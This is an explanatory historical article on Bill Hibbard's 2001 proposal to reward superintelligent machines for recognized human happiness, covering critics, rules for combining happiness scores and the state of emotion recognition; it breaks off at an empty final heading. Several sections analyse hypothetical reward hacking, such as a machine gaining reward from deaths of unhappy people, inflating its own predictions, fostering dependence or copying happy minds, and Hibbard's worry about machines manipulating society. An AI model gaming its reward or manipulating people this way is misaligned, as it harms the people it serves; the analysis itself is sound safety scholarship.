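# Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward superintelligent machines for human happiness

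## The problem Hibbard set out to answer in 2001

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed that engineers make superintelligent machines safe by rewarding them for human happiness. A superintelligent machine is one far more intelligent than any human. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build that recognition into much more capable machines, which would learn to increase the happiness they recognized. The plan was an early answer to the problem of how to give a superintelligence goals whose pursuit is good for people. Critics disputed it from 2002 on, and in 2012 Hibbard published a short admission of error.

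### A visualization researcher, an inventor and a warning

Hibbard came to machine intelligence from work on weather satellites. He studied mathematics and computer science at Wisconsin, joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center as a programmer in 1978, and finished a doctorate there in 1995. Scientists knew him for two free programs. Vis5D turned the output of weather simulations into three-dimensional animations that a user could steer, and its successor, VisAD, did similar work for almost any kind of numerical data. In *My Career at SSEC* (2006), Hibbard also recalls using machine learning in a program he wrote for fun around 1980 to play the board game Othello. It searched ahead through possible moves and learned how much weight to give each feature of a position. Nobody at the center could beat it. A count of commands used at a federal storm-forecasting office, which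 had installed the center's software, showed that staff ran the Othello program more than anything else.

In 1999 Hibbard took over VisFiles, a column in the quarterly newsletter of SIGGRAPH, the main professional society for computer graphics. He later called a column "a great opportunity to get things off your chest", and in February 2001 he used his to discuss something that had been on his mind since an artificial intelligence course in 1969. He was prompted by the keynote at SIGGRAPH's July 2000 conference, given by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines and speech recognition. The speech went over so well that the organizers asked Kurzweil back for another hour the next day.

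*The Human Machine Merger* (Kurzweil, 2001), the published transcript, rests on the argument that technical progress accelerates, which people who forecast by intuition forget. Kurzweil estimated the brain's raw capacity at 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020 and a thousand times as much by 2030. He also expected that by 2030 billions of microscopic robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and link its neurons to machines, and that by 2040 most human thinking would be nonbiological.

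Hibbard agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming but expected them later. Kurzweil predicted them in about 30 years. In his column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) estimated "about 100 years" but offered no calculation. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Kurzweil calculated that a century of progress at the pace of 2000 would take only roughly 25 years. Hibbard later moved toward Kurzweil's view. In a 2015 interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he told Muehlhauser that he generally deferred to Kurzweil's forecasts, which by then put human-level AI at 2029. Hibbard also acknowledged a 1983 bet, which he lost, that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013.

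The other part of the background was an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single self-copying robot can become many. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030 and saw only one realistic defense, which he called relinquishment. Societies would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, much as the United States had given up biological weapons. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but thought the risks worth taking. In a reply that October, *Promise and Peril* (2000), he called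 the technologies inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight.

Hibbard agreed with neither Joy nor Kurzweil. He thought a ban was hopeless because voters in a democracy would not turn down the prospect of wealth without work. He attributed the same pessimism to Joy, which was a little unfair, since Joy had called the policing of relinquishment difficult but not impossible. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines also worried Hibbard. He wrote that humans are selfish and most have roughly similar intelligence, so people who moved their minds into vastly larger machine brains would have everyone else at their mercy. A human mind that migrated into a machine would therefore need the same built-in concern for others as a machine designed from scratch. If people were going to build superintelligence anyway, and could not safely become it on their own terms, the remaining task was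 to decide what its motives should be.

### A mind that knows billions of people

Hibbard argued briefly that superintelligent machines are possible. Neuroscientists kept finding links between particular brain areas and particular mental behaviors, using evidence from injuries, brain scans and electrical stimulation. If physical brains did not explain minds, he argued, all of these links would be coincidences, which he considered absurd. He concluded that minds have a physical explanation, so people will eventually learn to build them, and to build larger ones than evolution did.

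In his 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard pointed out that the highest human IQ on record is only about twice the average, while the largest trucks, ships and computers are hundreds or thousands of times the average size. He expected machine minds to follow the second pattern, with IQs thousands to billions of times greater than ours. But an IQ score places a person relative to other people, so an IQ of a million does not describe anything. Hibbard seems to have recognized this problem, because he immediately proposed another measure, the number of people a mind can know well.

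He put the answer for humans at 150 to 200, a figure from the biologist Deric Bownds, who linked the large brains of early hominids to the advantage of living in groups of about that size. He saw no such limit for machines. Intelligent machines would develop on Internet servers, where companies could justify their cost by selling services to enormous numbers of customers. Hibbard relied on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network rises with the square of the number of people connected to it. Large networks therefore tend to absorb small ones, and Hibbard expected one or a few very large minds, each in close and constant contact with millions or billions of people.

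The 2001 column is mostly optimistic about a machine that knows everyone intimately. Such a machine could introduce people to their ideal mates, solve social problems better than any number of social workers, and invest so well that the stock market would lose its purpose. The conference paper treats the same ability as a danger. Economists and sociologists use statistics to estimate how people influence one another, but a machine that understood the mental states and interactions of billions of people would not have to estimate. Hibbard wrote that this would give it the power to "manipulate society in ways humans can never understand", which he called the real threat. Unlike the danger Joy feared, this one requires no robot body or self-copying machine, only a service that a great many people use and confide in.

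In October 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted a summary of Hibbard's ideas to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. A member named James Rogers objected that a machine with finite resources might store most people as slight variations on a typical human. He also thought Metcalfe's law did not belong in the argument. In *Re: New Singularity-relevant book*, Hibbard (2002) replied that human brains average people out because they are small, and that larger brains would hold billions of detailed models. Neither had evidence about machines of that size. Hibbard's worry does not depend on Metcalfe's law, only on some AI services becoming very large. By the 2015 interview, he could point to companies that were developing AI and already had hundreds of millions of users.

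This is a problem about goals because people could not supervise such a mind. *Götterdämmerung* (Hibbard, 2001), the opening chapter of a book draft, compared our future understanding of a superintelligent machine to our pets' understanding of us. Hibbard argued in the column that if the machine's interests ever conflicted with human ones, people would be unable to work out the consequences, so the designers had to get its values right beforehand. He did not trust the likely builders to do this unprompted, because corporations would want machines that value profit and governments would want machines that value effectiveness in war. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that ever since 2001 he had thought the largest risks from AI were political rather than technical.

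### Rules, and learning in place of rules

The best-known earlier answer came from fiction. In "Runaround", a story of March 1942, Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws in strict order of priority:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the first or second law.

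Joy and Hibbard both stated the laws. Hibbard rejected them, arguing that all laws are ambiguous and need a judge, and proposed learning instead. A newcomer needs a few ideas from machine learning to understand his alternative.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial which behaviors lead to more reward over time. Hibbard later gave the example of a program from the company DeepMind that played Atari video games. Its designers gave it no information about any particular game except that the goal was a high score. It taught itself to play by learning to estimate, from the picture on the screen, what score each move would lead to.

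*Reward* is the signal that such a learner tries to increase, in this case the score. Animals have rewards too, and Hibbard's talk outline *Brain evolution* (SSEC) gives "eating is good" and "injury is bad" as examples. Rewards are based on results, so the learner has to find its own ways to achieve them, which may include ways nobody thought of.

Hibbard usually called rewards "emotions" or "emotional values", which can mislead readers. He explained on the mailing list that he was following the biologists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, who held that emotions are essential to intelligence because they reinforce or select intelligent behavior. So when Hibbard writes that machines must love people, he is describing what should reinforce their behavior. He also expected these machines to be conscious, but the safety proposal can be stated without that assumption.

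In *supervised learning*, people supply the right answers. The column mentions investors who used learning programs to predict the prices of securities. One could train such a program on thousands of past days, giving it the prices up to each day and the next day's price as the correct answer. The program adjusts itself until its predictions come close to the answers, then predicts tomorrow's price.

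A *classifier* is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, and supervised learning is a common way to make one. For example, people might label several thousand photographs of faces as happy or unhappy. A program trained on those photographs can then sort new ones. It will use whatever features separate the two groups, which may not be the features the labelers had in mind.

Human life has no built-in score like an Atari game's, so anyone who wants to train a machine by reinforcement learning to serve people has to find another reward signal. Hibbard proposed getting this signal from something like the face classifier.

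### The texts

Hibbard set the idea out in several places within two years. The column, about 2,500 words long, appeared in February 2001 and summarizes the book draft, *Götterdämmerung*. Hibbard took that title from Wagner's opera about the destruction of the Norse gods; he expected people to treat superintelligent machines as new gods. The surviving version of the draft, which Hibbard put online, is dated 7 April 2001, but there must have been an earlier one, because the February column refers to the draft.

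Two conference pieces followed in 2002. *Emotions Versus Laws* has the clearest account of the threat and of the case against Asimov. In *Why Are We Conscious*, a poster for a consciousness conference that April, Hibbard (2002) argued that consciousness evolved to solve the reinforcement learning problem of working out which earlier behavior deserves the credit when a reward arrives late.

The academic publisher Kluwer released Hibbard's book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in October 2002. The publisher's notice, which McCarty (2002) circulated in *16.269 new Kluwer books*, lists it at 236 pages and $115. The book has 20 chapters, up from 16 in the draft, with new ones on the state of machine intelligence, "brain engineering" and public policy for information technology. Hibbard makes the same three-part argument in the column, the draft and the book: that humans will create superintelligent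 machines, that those machines must love all humans, and that humans must decide whether to become such machines themselves.

Probably few people read the book at that price, and Hibbard complained in 2015 that he could not give copies away because the publisher held the copyright. The column was free, and Hibbard says in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his running list of his own writings, that it "defines my basic position".

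## The 2001 design: recognized happiness as a machine's reward

Hibbard describes his design in a few paragraphs of the February 2001 column, soon after rejecting Asimov's laws. He wrote that machines should want people to be happy and to prosper, and he called that wish love. He wanted "unconditional love for all humans" to be their primary, innate emotion. Hibbard used "emotion" to mean whatever reinforces behavior, so he was describing a reward, and the rest of the passage explains how engineers could produce it.

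### From a face to a reward

Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's facial expressions, voices and body language. These classifiers would have no goals. In the 2002 conference paper, Hibbard added "other human behaviors" to the evidence they could use, and wrote that such learning should not be difficult.

Engineers then hard-wire the finished classifier into a more intelligent machine, which receives positive reward when people are happy and negative reward when they are unhappy. Hibbard compared this built-in reward with the innate human emotions about food, warmth and danger. People are born finding warmth pleasant and learn many ways to keep warm.

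Hibbard gave no separate argument in the column for fixing the classifier, but a later passage shows that he expected hard-wired emotions to be powerful. He supposed that people who moved their minds into machines would bring their selfish emotions with them, then unlearn them under "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement" from the hard-wired emotions. The drawback of a fixed classifier is that a superintelligence would keep judging happiness by what a much simpler machine had learned. Hibbard later gave up the fixed classifier.

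A machine rewarded only for people's current expressions would serve them badly. If it persuaded someone with a decaying tooth to see a dentist, the person would look miserable in the chair, and the machine would get a negative reward for good advice. Hibbard therefore wanted machines to learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices, and to use the predictions as reward. The machine would then be rewarded for the advice, because the predicted month without pain would outweigh the unhappiness of the visit.

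A program that plays a video game also makes predictions, but its reward is the score, which comes from the game. In the 2001 column, the prediction itself is the reward, so a machine could do well by making overly optimistic predictions. The column contains no safeguard against this. Hibbard (2005) added one four years later in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, where the part of the machine that makes predictions gets a separate reward for accuracy.

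In the column, Hibbard also lets machines predict measures of people's quality of life, "such as health and wealth", and count those as reward. He did not explain why. One advantage is that these measures don't depend on people's expressions, so a machine might notice that a cheerful person was seriously ill. But they can also conflict with happiness, as when a mountaineer enjoys climbing that puts her health at risk. In the conference paper, Hibbard left out health and wealth and compared his machines to a democracy, which trusts people to judge their own interests. By 2005 he explicitly preferred people's own expressions of happiness to any complex formula for well-being, because relying on them respected people's freedom most.

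As a last addition, Hibbard suggested rewarding machines when people want to be with them. People who love someone usually want to be with that person, but he thought it could be dangerous to give machines the same wish, because people might, like the film star Greta Garbo, want to be alone. Under his proposal, a machine could gain reward by telling good jokes but not by locking someone in a room with it. He expected such machines to attract people without forcing themselves on anyone.

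That deals with force, but a machine could also become wanted, and earn the same reward, by making itself indispensable or gradually taking the place of a person's friends. Hibbard was aware of dependence, since the chapter on good and bad machines in his book draft has a section called "Increasing Human Dependence". But in the column, he expected people's relationship with the machine to be the most exciting thing in their lives, and he welcomed this.

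### The design in symbols, and its gaps

Hibbard gave no formulas. The notation that follows is not his, but it makes it easier to see which parts of the design he supplied. Number the people 1 to n, and let xᵢ be everything the machine sees and hears of person i. The classifier H turns this into a score for recognized happiness:

hᵢ = H(xᵢ)

A combining rule C then turns everyone's scores into the reward R:

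R = C(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

To include prediction, replace each hᵢ with a forecast fᵢ of that person's future happiness. The other additions need two more terms, qᵢ for quality of life and wᵢ for how much the person wants the machine's company. The simplest way to include them is to give each person an overall score

sᵢ = fᵢ + a·qᵢ + b·wᵢ

and to combine those scores instead. The weights a and b decide how much happiness a machine should give up for a gain in someone's health, or in its own popularity. Hibbard gave no values for them, and he did not say that the terms should be added at all.

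Hibbard wrote more about H than about anything else, but he still left out a lot. In the column, he did not specify who would label the training examples, or whether the output would be a verdict of happy or unhappy or a number on a scale. He also did not explain how to compare people who show their feelings differently. If a reserved person and an exuberant one are equally content, a classifier that relies on facial expressions may well give the exuberant one a higher score.

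He also left the word "happiness" undefined in 2001. In the conference paper he asked machines to balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness, and in the 2005 paper he settled on long-term life satisfaction. When pressed about this on the SL4 mailing list in June 2006, Hibbard explained that people recognize such satisfaction in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation. He said that the whole way people live expresses their emotions. A machine that could recognize all that would need far more than a camera and a microphone, and a more complex classifier than the simple one he described in 2001.

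The 2001 design also doesn't specify a learning method. Hibbard explained why in a 2006 email argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence who was criticizing the design in a draft book chapter. Hibbard told him that he had specified no algorithm because nobody knew the algorithms that intelligence requires. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page for readers of the chapter, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. This is a fair defense of omitting the learning method, since one can propose what to reward without knowing how the learner will work, but it doesn't cover the classifier, which is where the motive comes from. Hibbard also recalled using the phrase "supervised learning" in 2001 to mean reinforcement by outside trainers. The phrase is not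 in the column, which leaves open whether people would label examples beforehand or correct the machine as it went along.

Baum (2020), writing about machines that would act on society's combined ethical views, divides the design problem into decisions about whose views count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The same decisions arise when a machine combines people's happiness. Hibbard wrote mostly about measurement. On standing, he wanted machines to love all humans, including those who had migrated into machines, but his column doesn't mention the dead or people not yet born. On aggregation, he gave one warning and one comparison.

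These gaps matter more because Hibbard hoped governments would make the design compulsory, just as they regulate cars and household chemicals. An inspector can check whether a car has seat belts, but would need to know H and C to check whether a machine loved all humans.

### A column in a professional quarterly

Some of the vagueness comes from the kind of text this was. Critics have described it as a peer-reviewed paper to support an argument. In an email of 6 June 2006, which Hibbard put online, Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but his chapter singled out Hibbard because he had published the passage in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". The editors of the volume containing the chapter wanted Yudkowsky to quote specific people. He had read Hibbard's book online and then searched the journal articles for a quotation with the same ideas. In 2008 he again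 cited the passage's publication in a peer-reviewed journal as evidence that he was not attacking a straw man.

In 2001, Hibbard himself called the text a column. It opens with "This column", and the contents page of his book draft links to it as a summary in a "*Computer Graphics* VisFiles column". *The Top Five Problems that Motivated My Work* (Hibbard, 2004), which looks back at his visualization work, also cites an earlier installment as a "VisFiles column". Hibbard added to the confusion in the 2006 emails, where he wrote of "my 2001 paper" and let the phrase "peer-reviewed" pass without comment.

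*Computer Graphics*, the SIGGRAPH quarterly, looks more like a society magazine than a journal, judging by the contents listed in Beebe's (2017) University of Utah bibliography, although Beebe calls it a journal. Hibbard's three pages appeared alongside articles on emotion in computer games, the history of a drafting program and the work of SIGGRAPH's public policy committee. The previous issue included the executive committee's minutes and a page of comics. ACM SIGGRAPH's catalog, the *Master Collection*, lists the quarterly issues separately from the conference proceedings and gives the focus of the May 1999 issue as "Special Issue on the Columns".

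Hibbard's article is best described as a column in a professional society's quarterly, not a paper in an AI journal. None of these listings includes the editors' refereeing policy, so peer review can't be ruled out, but they offer no evidence of it, and it would have been strange to send a regular columnist's pages to referees. In November 2001, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan printed a translation with Hibbard's permission, adding a translator's note explaining who Garbo was.

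Hibbard did propose this design, and he defended the same two stages in a conference paper and a book. The column, however, was not a finished, refereed specification.

### Why not maximize the average?

In the column, Hibbard warned against the obvious choice for C, the average, because machines that maximized average human happiness might be rewarded for behavior "that caused the deaths of unhappy people". He repeated the warning in the conference paper and on a slide titled *What is This Thing Called Love?*, which includes the phrase "NOT a single value for average human happiness".

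If a machine scores three people's happiness at 9, 8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the average is 6. If the third person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 8.5. To get the same reward by helping, the machine would have to raise that person's happiness from 1 to 8.5, which is probably much harder. The machine would then gain from the death of the person at 8, who is now below the average, because the average would rise to 9. Grief among the survivors would reduce the gain, but the first death would still raise the average unless the two survivors lost at least 5 points between them.

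Adding up the scores would not reliably avoid this. On the same scale, the total falls from 18 to 17 when the third person dies, so the death brings no reward. But Hibbard wanted unhappiness to count as negative. If 5 is neutral, the three people score +4, +3 and −4, and the death raises the total from 3 to 7. Using a total would also reward a machine for continually increasing the number of moderately happy people.

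Hibbard's alternative to averaging people's happiness was modeled on a mother's love for her children. She values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. Unlike an average, this model treats the death of a child as a loss that the happiness of the others cannot turn into a gain, and it gives a struggling child more attention than one who is doing well. But it does not provide a rule for choosing between people. A mother with one free evening and two unhappy children still has to decide whom to help, and Hibbard's machine would face that choice among billions of people.

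Hibbard objected to reducing a machine's values to "a single number", but a reinforcement learner has to be able to rank outcomes, usually by giving each one a number. One alternative could be to reward only actions that make somebody happier and nobody less happy, but with billions of people involved, hardly any action would qualify. Hibbard later accepted a single number himself. Restating the proposal in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) wrote of combining many minds' happiness "into a single reinforcement value".

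In 2002 Hibbard had hoped that machines could learn from people how to balance conflicting interests. The conference paper proposes that human teachers show the first intelligent machines how to handle such conflicts, and Hibbard added that the teachers should be sane and have good will toward others. The machines would be good students because they would want to please their teachers. This is circular, because a machine that learns in order to please its teachers gives weight to their happiness and so already needs some rule for weighing it against everybody else's. Pleasing the teachers is a poor guide when their interests conflict with other people's.

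### The rules of 2005 and 2006

Hibbard proposed a specific rule in the 2005 paper, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that people who did not know what position they would hold in society would want wealth distributed so that the worst-off did as well as possible. Hibbard applied this idea to happiness, so machines would try to raise the happiness of the least happy people, and R would be the lowest of the scores. He thought this suited a future that nobody could foresee, and he pointed out that parents and modern welfare states already behave a little like this.

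On its own, the rule makes the problem of killing worse. If the person who scores 1 dies, the lowest score rises from 1 to 8, a bigger increase than under the average. Hibbard saw that machines might cause the deaths of people whom nothing could console, and he proposed to keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible score. The death would then lower R from 1 to 0.

Combined with the rule about the least happy, however, this means that a single death fixes the lowest score at 0, because the machine cannot help the dead. The reward then no longer depends on the machine's behavior. Hibbard came close to noticing this problem. He worried that an inconsolably unhappy person could distort Rawls's principle until machines neglected everyone else, and hoped that a superintelligence would find nobody inconsolable. But his rule about death made every dead person inconsolable by definition.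 Hibbard could have fixed the problem by comparing the next lowest scores when two outcomes tie on the lowest, and so on up to the living, but he did not propose this.

By the next summer he had moved to something softer. On 7 June 2006 Hibbard sent Yudkowsky six conditions that a fair test of his ideas should include. Three of them concern how well the machine understands people. The other three are about combining their happiness:

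- The machine scores people after death as maximally unhappy.
- It combines scores in a way, "such as by averaging", that gives no motive simply to increase or decrease the number of people.
- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.

The table applies the rules to the people at 9, 8 and 1, assuming nobody has died before. Hibbard did not say how much more unhappiness should count than happiness, so the last row assumes that 5 is neutral and that each point below it counts three times as much as a point above it.

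| How the machine combines scores | No change | The person at 1 dies | A new person at 10 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the living | 6 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Lowest score among the living | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Lowest score, with the dead at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, with the dead at 0 | 6 | 5.67 | 7 |
| Average, with the dead at 0 and unhappiness tripled | −1.67 | −2.67 | 0 |

Scoring the dead at 0 does what Hibbard wanted in this example, because the average falls from 6 to 5.67 when the unhappy person dies. Giving unhappiness extra weight helps further, because the death then lowers the machine's reward by a full point instead of a third of a point.

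The protection is weakest for the people who most need it, though. With simple averaging, the death of the person at 9 would lower the machine's reward by 3 points, the death of the person at 1 would lower it by a third of a point, and the death of someone already at 0 would not change it. If the death of the person at 0 benefited others even slightly, the reward would rise. Even the death of the person at 1 would raise it if two exhausted relatives gained more than one point of happiness between them as a result. Hibbard therefore overstated the protection when he restated the rule in 2008 and wrote that machines would then "always see death as an event to avoid".

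The problem is narrower if the machine scores people by their predicted future happiness, because the death of someone who is desperate today but likely to recover would then count as a loss. The machine would be indifferent only to the deaths of people it predicts will stay at minimum happiness permanently, and Hibbard doubted that a superintelligence would encounter any. Scoring death below the worst possible life would make every death count as a loss, but the machine might then keep someone alive in permanent agony against their will. Hibbard recognized in 2005 that this touched on euthanasia, and he concluded that a political process would have to settle such values.

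Averaging only partly prevents the machine from gaining reward by adding people. Doubling the population with another three people at 9, 8 and 1 leaves the average at 6, whereas it would double a total. But adding one person at 10 raises the average to 7. In general, a new person raises the machine's reward if they are happier than the current average and lowers it if they are less happy. Hibbard expected in the column that people would copy human minds into artificial brains, which would make this easy to exploit. Adding ten copies of the person at 9 to the original three would raise the average from 6 to about 8.3, while the person at 1 stayed just as unhappy.

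The rule about the dead makes this incentive stronger. If the machine counts seven dead people at 0 along with the three living ones, the average drops to 1.8, and adding a person with a score as low as 2 would raise it. Hibbard did not say whether people who died before the machine existed should count. If they do, the average starts very low, and almost any new life raises it.

Giving extra weight to unhappiness comes closest to the mother in the column. With the weights in the table, a one-point improvement for the person at 1 adds three times as much to the machine's reward as the same improvement for the person at 9. Hibbard claimed in 2008 that this weighting would prevent the tyranny of the majority, in which most people want to oppress a few. He had used the same sentence in 2005 about raising the happiness of the least happy. The claim is much closer to the truth there, because that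 rule is stronger than extra weighting.

Oppressing one person might lower that person's happiness from 6 to 1 and raise everyone else's from 7 to 8. If nine people benefit, the weighted average falls and the machine has no reason to help them, but if nineteen benefit, it rises. A heavier weight only means that a larger majority is needed, and large majorities are easy to find among billions of people. Making the weight so heavy that no majority could outweigh one victim leads back to Rawls's principle and its problem with people nobody can console.

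If machines help people who look unhappy, people could learn to feign unhappiness to get help. A classifier trained on sincere expressions might not detect the pretense. Hibbard did not discuss this problem.

Yudkowsky dismissed the 2006 rules as deck chairs on the *Titanic* because he objected to how the machine would learn what happiness is. The rules also have separate faults. Every calculation here assumes that the machine can measure each person's happiness perfectly, and even then a bad rule for combining the scores can reward it for a person's death.

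## What machines could read in faces and voices in 2001, and can now

Hibbard expected measuring people's happiness to be the easy part of his design. In 2002 he wrote that simple machines should have little difficulty learning to recognize it. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a 2003 post to the SL4 mailing list, he wrote that engineers could implement the reward with "current or near-future machine learning technology" for recognizing emotions in faces, voices and body language.

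Hibbard needed this to be true because he thought a machine must have values before it can learn much else. A machine cannot understand a goal written in words, such as universal altruism, until it has connected the words to sights and sounds, and it needs some reward to drive that learning. A classifier avoids this problem because it defines happiness by what a camera and a microphone pick up. Hibbard also thought real machine intelligence was decades away, so engineers would have the classifier long before they had an intelligent machine to put it in.

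Recognizing happiness can mean reading an expression, inferring a feeling or judging whether a person's life is going well. A program that detects the corners of a waitress's mouth rising on camera has read her expression. To conclude that she is pleased, it has to infer a feeling, and it may be wrong, because her job requires her to smile. To conclude that her life is going well, it would need information about her health, her marriage and whether she ever wanted to be a waitress. Researchers in 2001 had made real progress on reading expressions but much less on inferring feelings, and their programs were not designed to assess how well someone's life was going.

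### How a program learned to read a face

Much of the work on faces relied on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial movement into 44 "action units", 30 of which correspond to particular muscles. Trained coders watch video in slow motion and note which units occur. Raised lip corners are unit 12. The smile that psychologists associate with real pleasure also includes unit 6, in which another muscle lifts the cheeks.

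The system has no codes for emotions such as joy. Kanade, Cohn and Tian stressed in *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis* that it describes only movements, and that coders need a separate scheme to translate combinations of movements into emotions. Ekman had proposed such a link, holding that six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust) each have a distinctive expression that is the same everywhere. Researchers designed most early programs to sort faces into those six categories.

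A program published in 2001 shows how such a classifier worked. Tian, Kanade and Cohn, in *Recognizing Action Units for Facial Expression Analysis*, chose to detect action units instead of emotions, in four steps:

1. The program found the face in the first frame of a video, and a person corrected the outlines of the lips, eyes and other features by hand.
2. It followed those features through the later frames and checked for new wrinkles, such as the lines beside the eyes.
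3. It reduced what it found to 15 numbers for the upper face and 9 for the lower face, covering such things as the movement of the brows and the shape of the lips.
4. Two neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights, used the numbers to determine which action units were present.

Human coders supplied the correct answers for training. On test clips the program averaged 96.4% for the upper face and 96.7% for the lower face. It still averaged 93.3% on 122 clips from a separate collection, which other researchers had recorded and coded.

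Training and testing programs like this takes a lot of labelled video. The largest collection of the time, now known as the Cohn-Kanade database, came out in 2000 with 2,105 clips of 182 people. An experimenter told each person to perform 23 facial displays, starting and ending with a neutral face. Kanade and colleagues had a second coder check about 15% of the coded clips. The two coders' agreement on movements at their peak was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore agree quite well about what a face is doing, and a program can learn from their labels.

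Results for the six emotions were more mixed. *Automatic Analysis of Facial Expressions*, a December 2000 survey by Pantic and Rothkrantz, cited an accuracy of 87% for trained human observers. Several programs matched or beat this, including one that scored 98% on 52 clips of eight people. But some of the best scores came from easy tests. One program scored 100% on the same 94 photographs used to train it. Another scored 89% on people it had been trained on and 73% on strangers, and a third program's score fell from 92% to 75% when it was tested on a new person. A program trained on one person's face failed on everyone else's.

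Most of the programs also required a frontal view and steady lighting, and could not handle beards or glasses. One sometimes misclassified lip biting as a smile. Pantic and Rothkrantz concluded that none of the problems they discussed had been solved "in the general case".

Others shared Hibbard's optimism, though. In August 2001, KurzweilAI's *Program detects emotions in facial expressions* reported on a program from the University of California, San Diego, that read faces. Its project manager, the biologist Terrence Sejnowski, thought a computer might someday read its user as well as a best friend does. Within about ten years, specialists considered recognizing the six basic emotions in pictures and video a largely solved problem. If Hibbard meant telling a happy expression from an unhappy one under good conditions, "near-future" was a fair forecast.

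### Why posed faces were easier

Nearly all of these scores came from people who made faces on request. A person posing for a researcher looks at the camera, keeps quiet and shows one emotion at a time, usually at full strength. Posing also solves the labelling problem, because a researcher who asks someone to look happy can label the picture "happy" without finding out what the person felt.

Ordinary expressions are harder to read than posed ones. People rarely make the full textbook face for an emotion and more often just tighten their lips or move their brows a little. Deliberate and spontaneous movements also use separate nerve pathways, so they differ in symmetry and timing. For example, Kanade and colleagues noted that many people spontaneously raise their outer brows while their inner brows stay still, but few can do so on purpose. A program trained only on posed faces may therefore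 learn patterns that do not hold for spontaneous ones.

The same research group soon tried spontaneous expressions. In *A Comparative Study of Alternative FACS Coding Algorithms*, Cohn, Kanade and colleagues described their work as the first attempt to detect action units automatically in natural behavior. They used video of young men being interrogated about a staged theft, some of whom were lying. The program distinguished blinks from non-blinks perfectly but was only 57% accurate on brow movements.

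Lowered brows caused most of the difficulty. The researchers had only 13 examples, most of them faint, and accuracy rose to 80% when they left those out. Human coders struggled too, agreeing on 77% of raised brows but only 52% of lowered ones. A lowered brow is one of the standard signs of displeasure, so Hibbard's machine would need to detect it to receive its negative reward. But people also lower their brows when they concentrate, so a machine that counted every lowered brow as unhappiness might learn to interrupt them.

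### What voices gave away

Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, one of the founding books on computers and emotion, distinguished how excited a person is from whether the feeling is positive or negative. Excitement is fairly easy to hear in a voice, because fear, anger and joy all tend to make speech faster and louder. It is much harder to tell from sound alone whether the excitement is pleasant. People who hear sentences with neutral wording identify the emotion only about 60% of the time, and they often confuse anger with enthusiasm.

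Picard reported that there was no reliable way to tell positive from negative feeling by the sound of a voice. Hibbard's proposal depends on that difference, because a machine that detected only excitement would be rewarded for fury as much as for delight. One small experiment had separated approving from disapproving sentences with 65% to 88% accuracy, but the program needed separate training for each speaker. Faces show more clearly than voices whether a feeling is pleasant, so Picard expected a combination of the two to work best. However, researchers had mostly studied the faces of people who were not talking, because speech changes the shape of the mouth.

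The gap between acted and real behavior also appeared in voices. In *How to find trouble in communication*, Batliner, Fischer and colleagues (2003) tested the same set of measurements, including pitch, loudness and timing, on three kinds of German speech. An actor pretended to be angry at a faulty appointment-booking system. Less experienced speakers read neutral and angry sentences aloud. A further group believed they were making appointments with a real automatic system, but a hidden person was following a script of misunderstandings designed to annoy them.

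| Kind of speech | Neutral words identified | Angry or marked words identified |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| People reading aloud | 82.0% | 71.6% |
| People using the fake system | 75.4% | 70.6% |

Guessing at random would score 50% in each column. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because nobody had told those speakers when to be angry. The researchers instead marked words with odd pauses, heavy emphasis or exaggeratedly clear pronunciation, and the program looked for those. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the program had trained on other words from the same speakers.

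Batliner, Fischer and colleagues described the problem in an earlier paper on the same project, *Desperately Seeking Emotions*: "the closer we get to real life applications, the less visible is emotion". Actors display anger because someone has asked them to. Annoyed users of the fake system could instead repeat themselves or insult the machine, which one of them called a snore-bag. Many did not try to show their feelings at all, because they thought they were talking to a computer. The researchers decided to look for any sign of trouble in the conversation, including repetition, rather than for anger itself.

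People may be less expressive with a machine than with each other. This could be a problem for Hibbard's machines, which would talk to people constantly and whose reward would depend on what people show them. Hibbard might have replied that people would behave differently with a machine they loved, but no one could test that in 2001.

### Whether a smile reveals happiness

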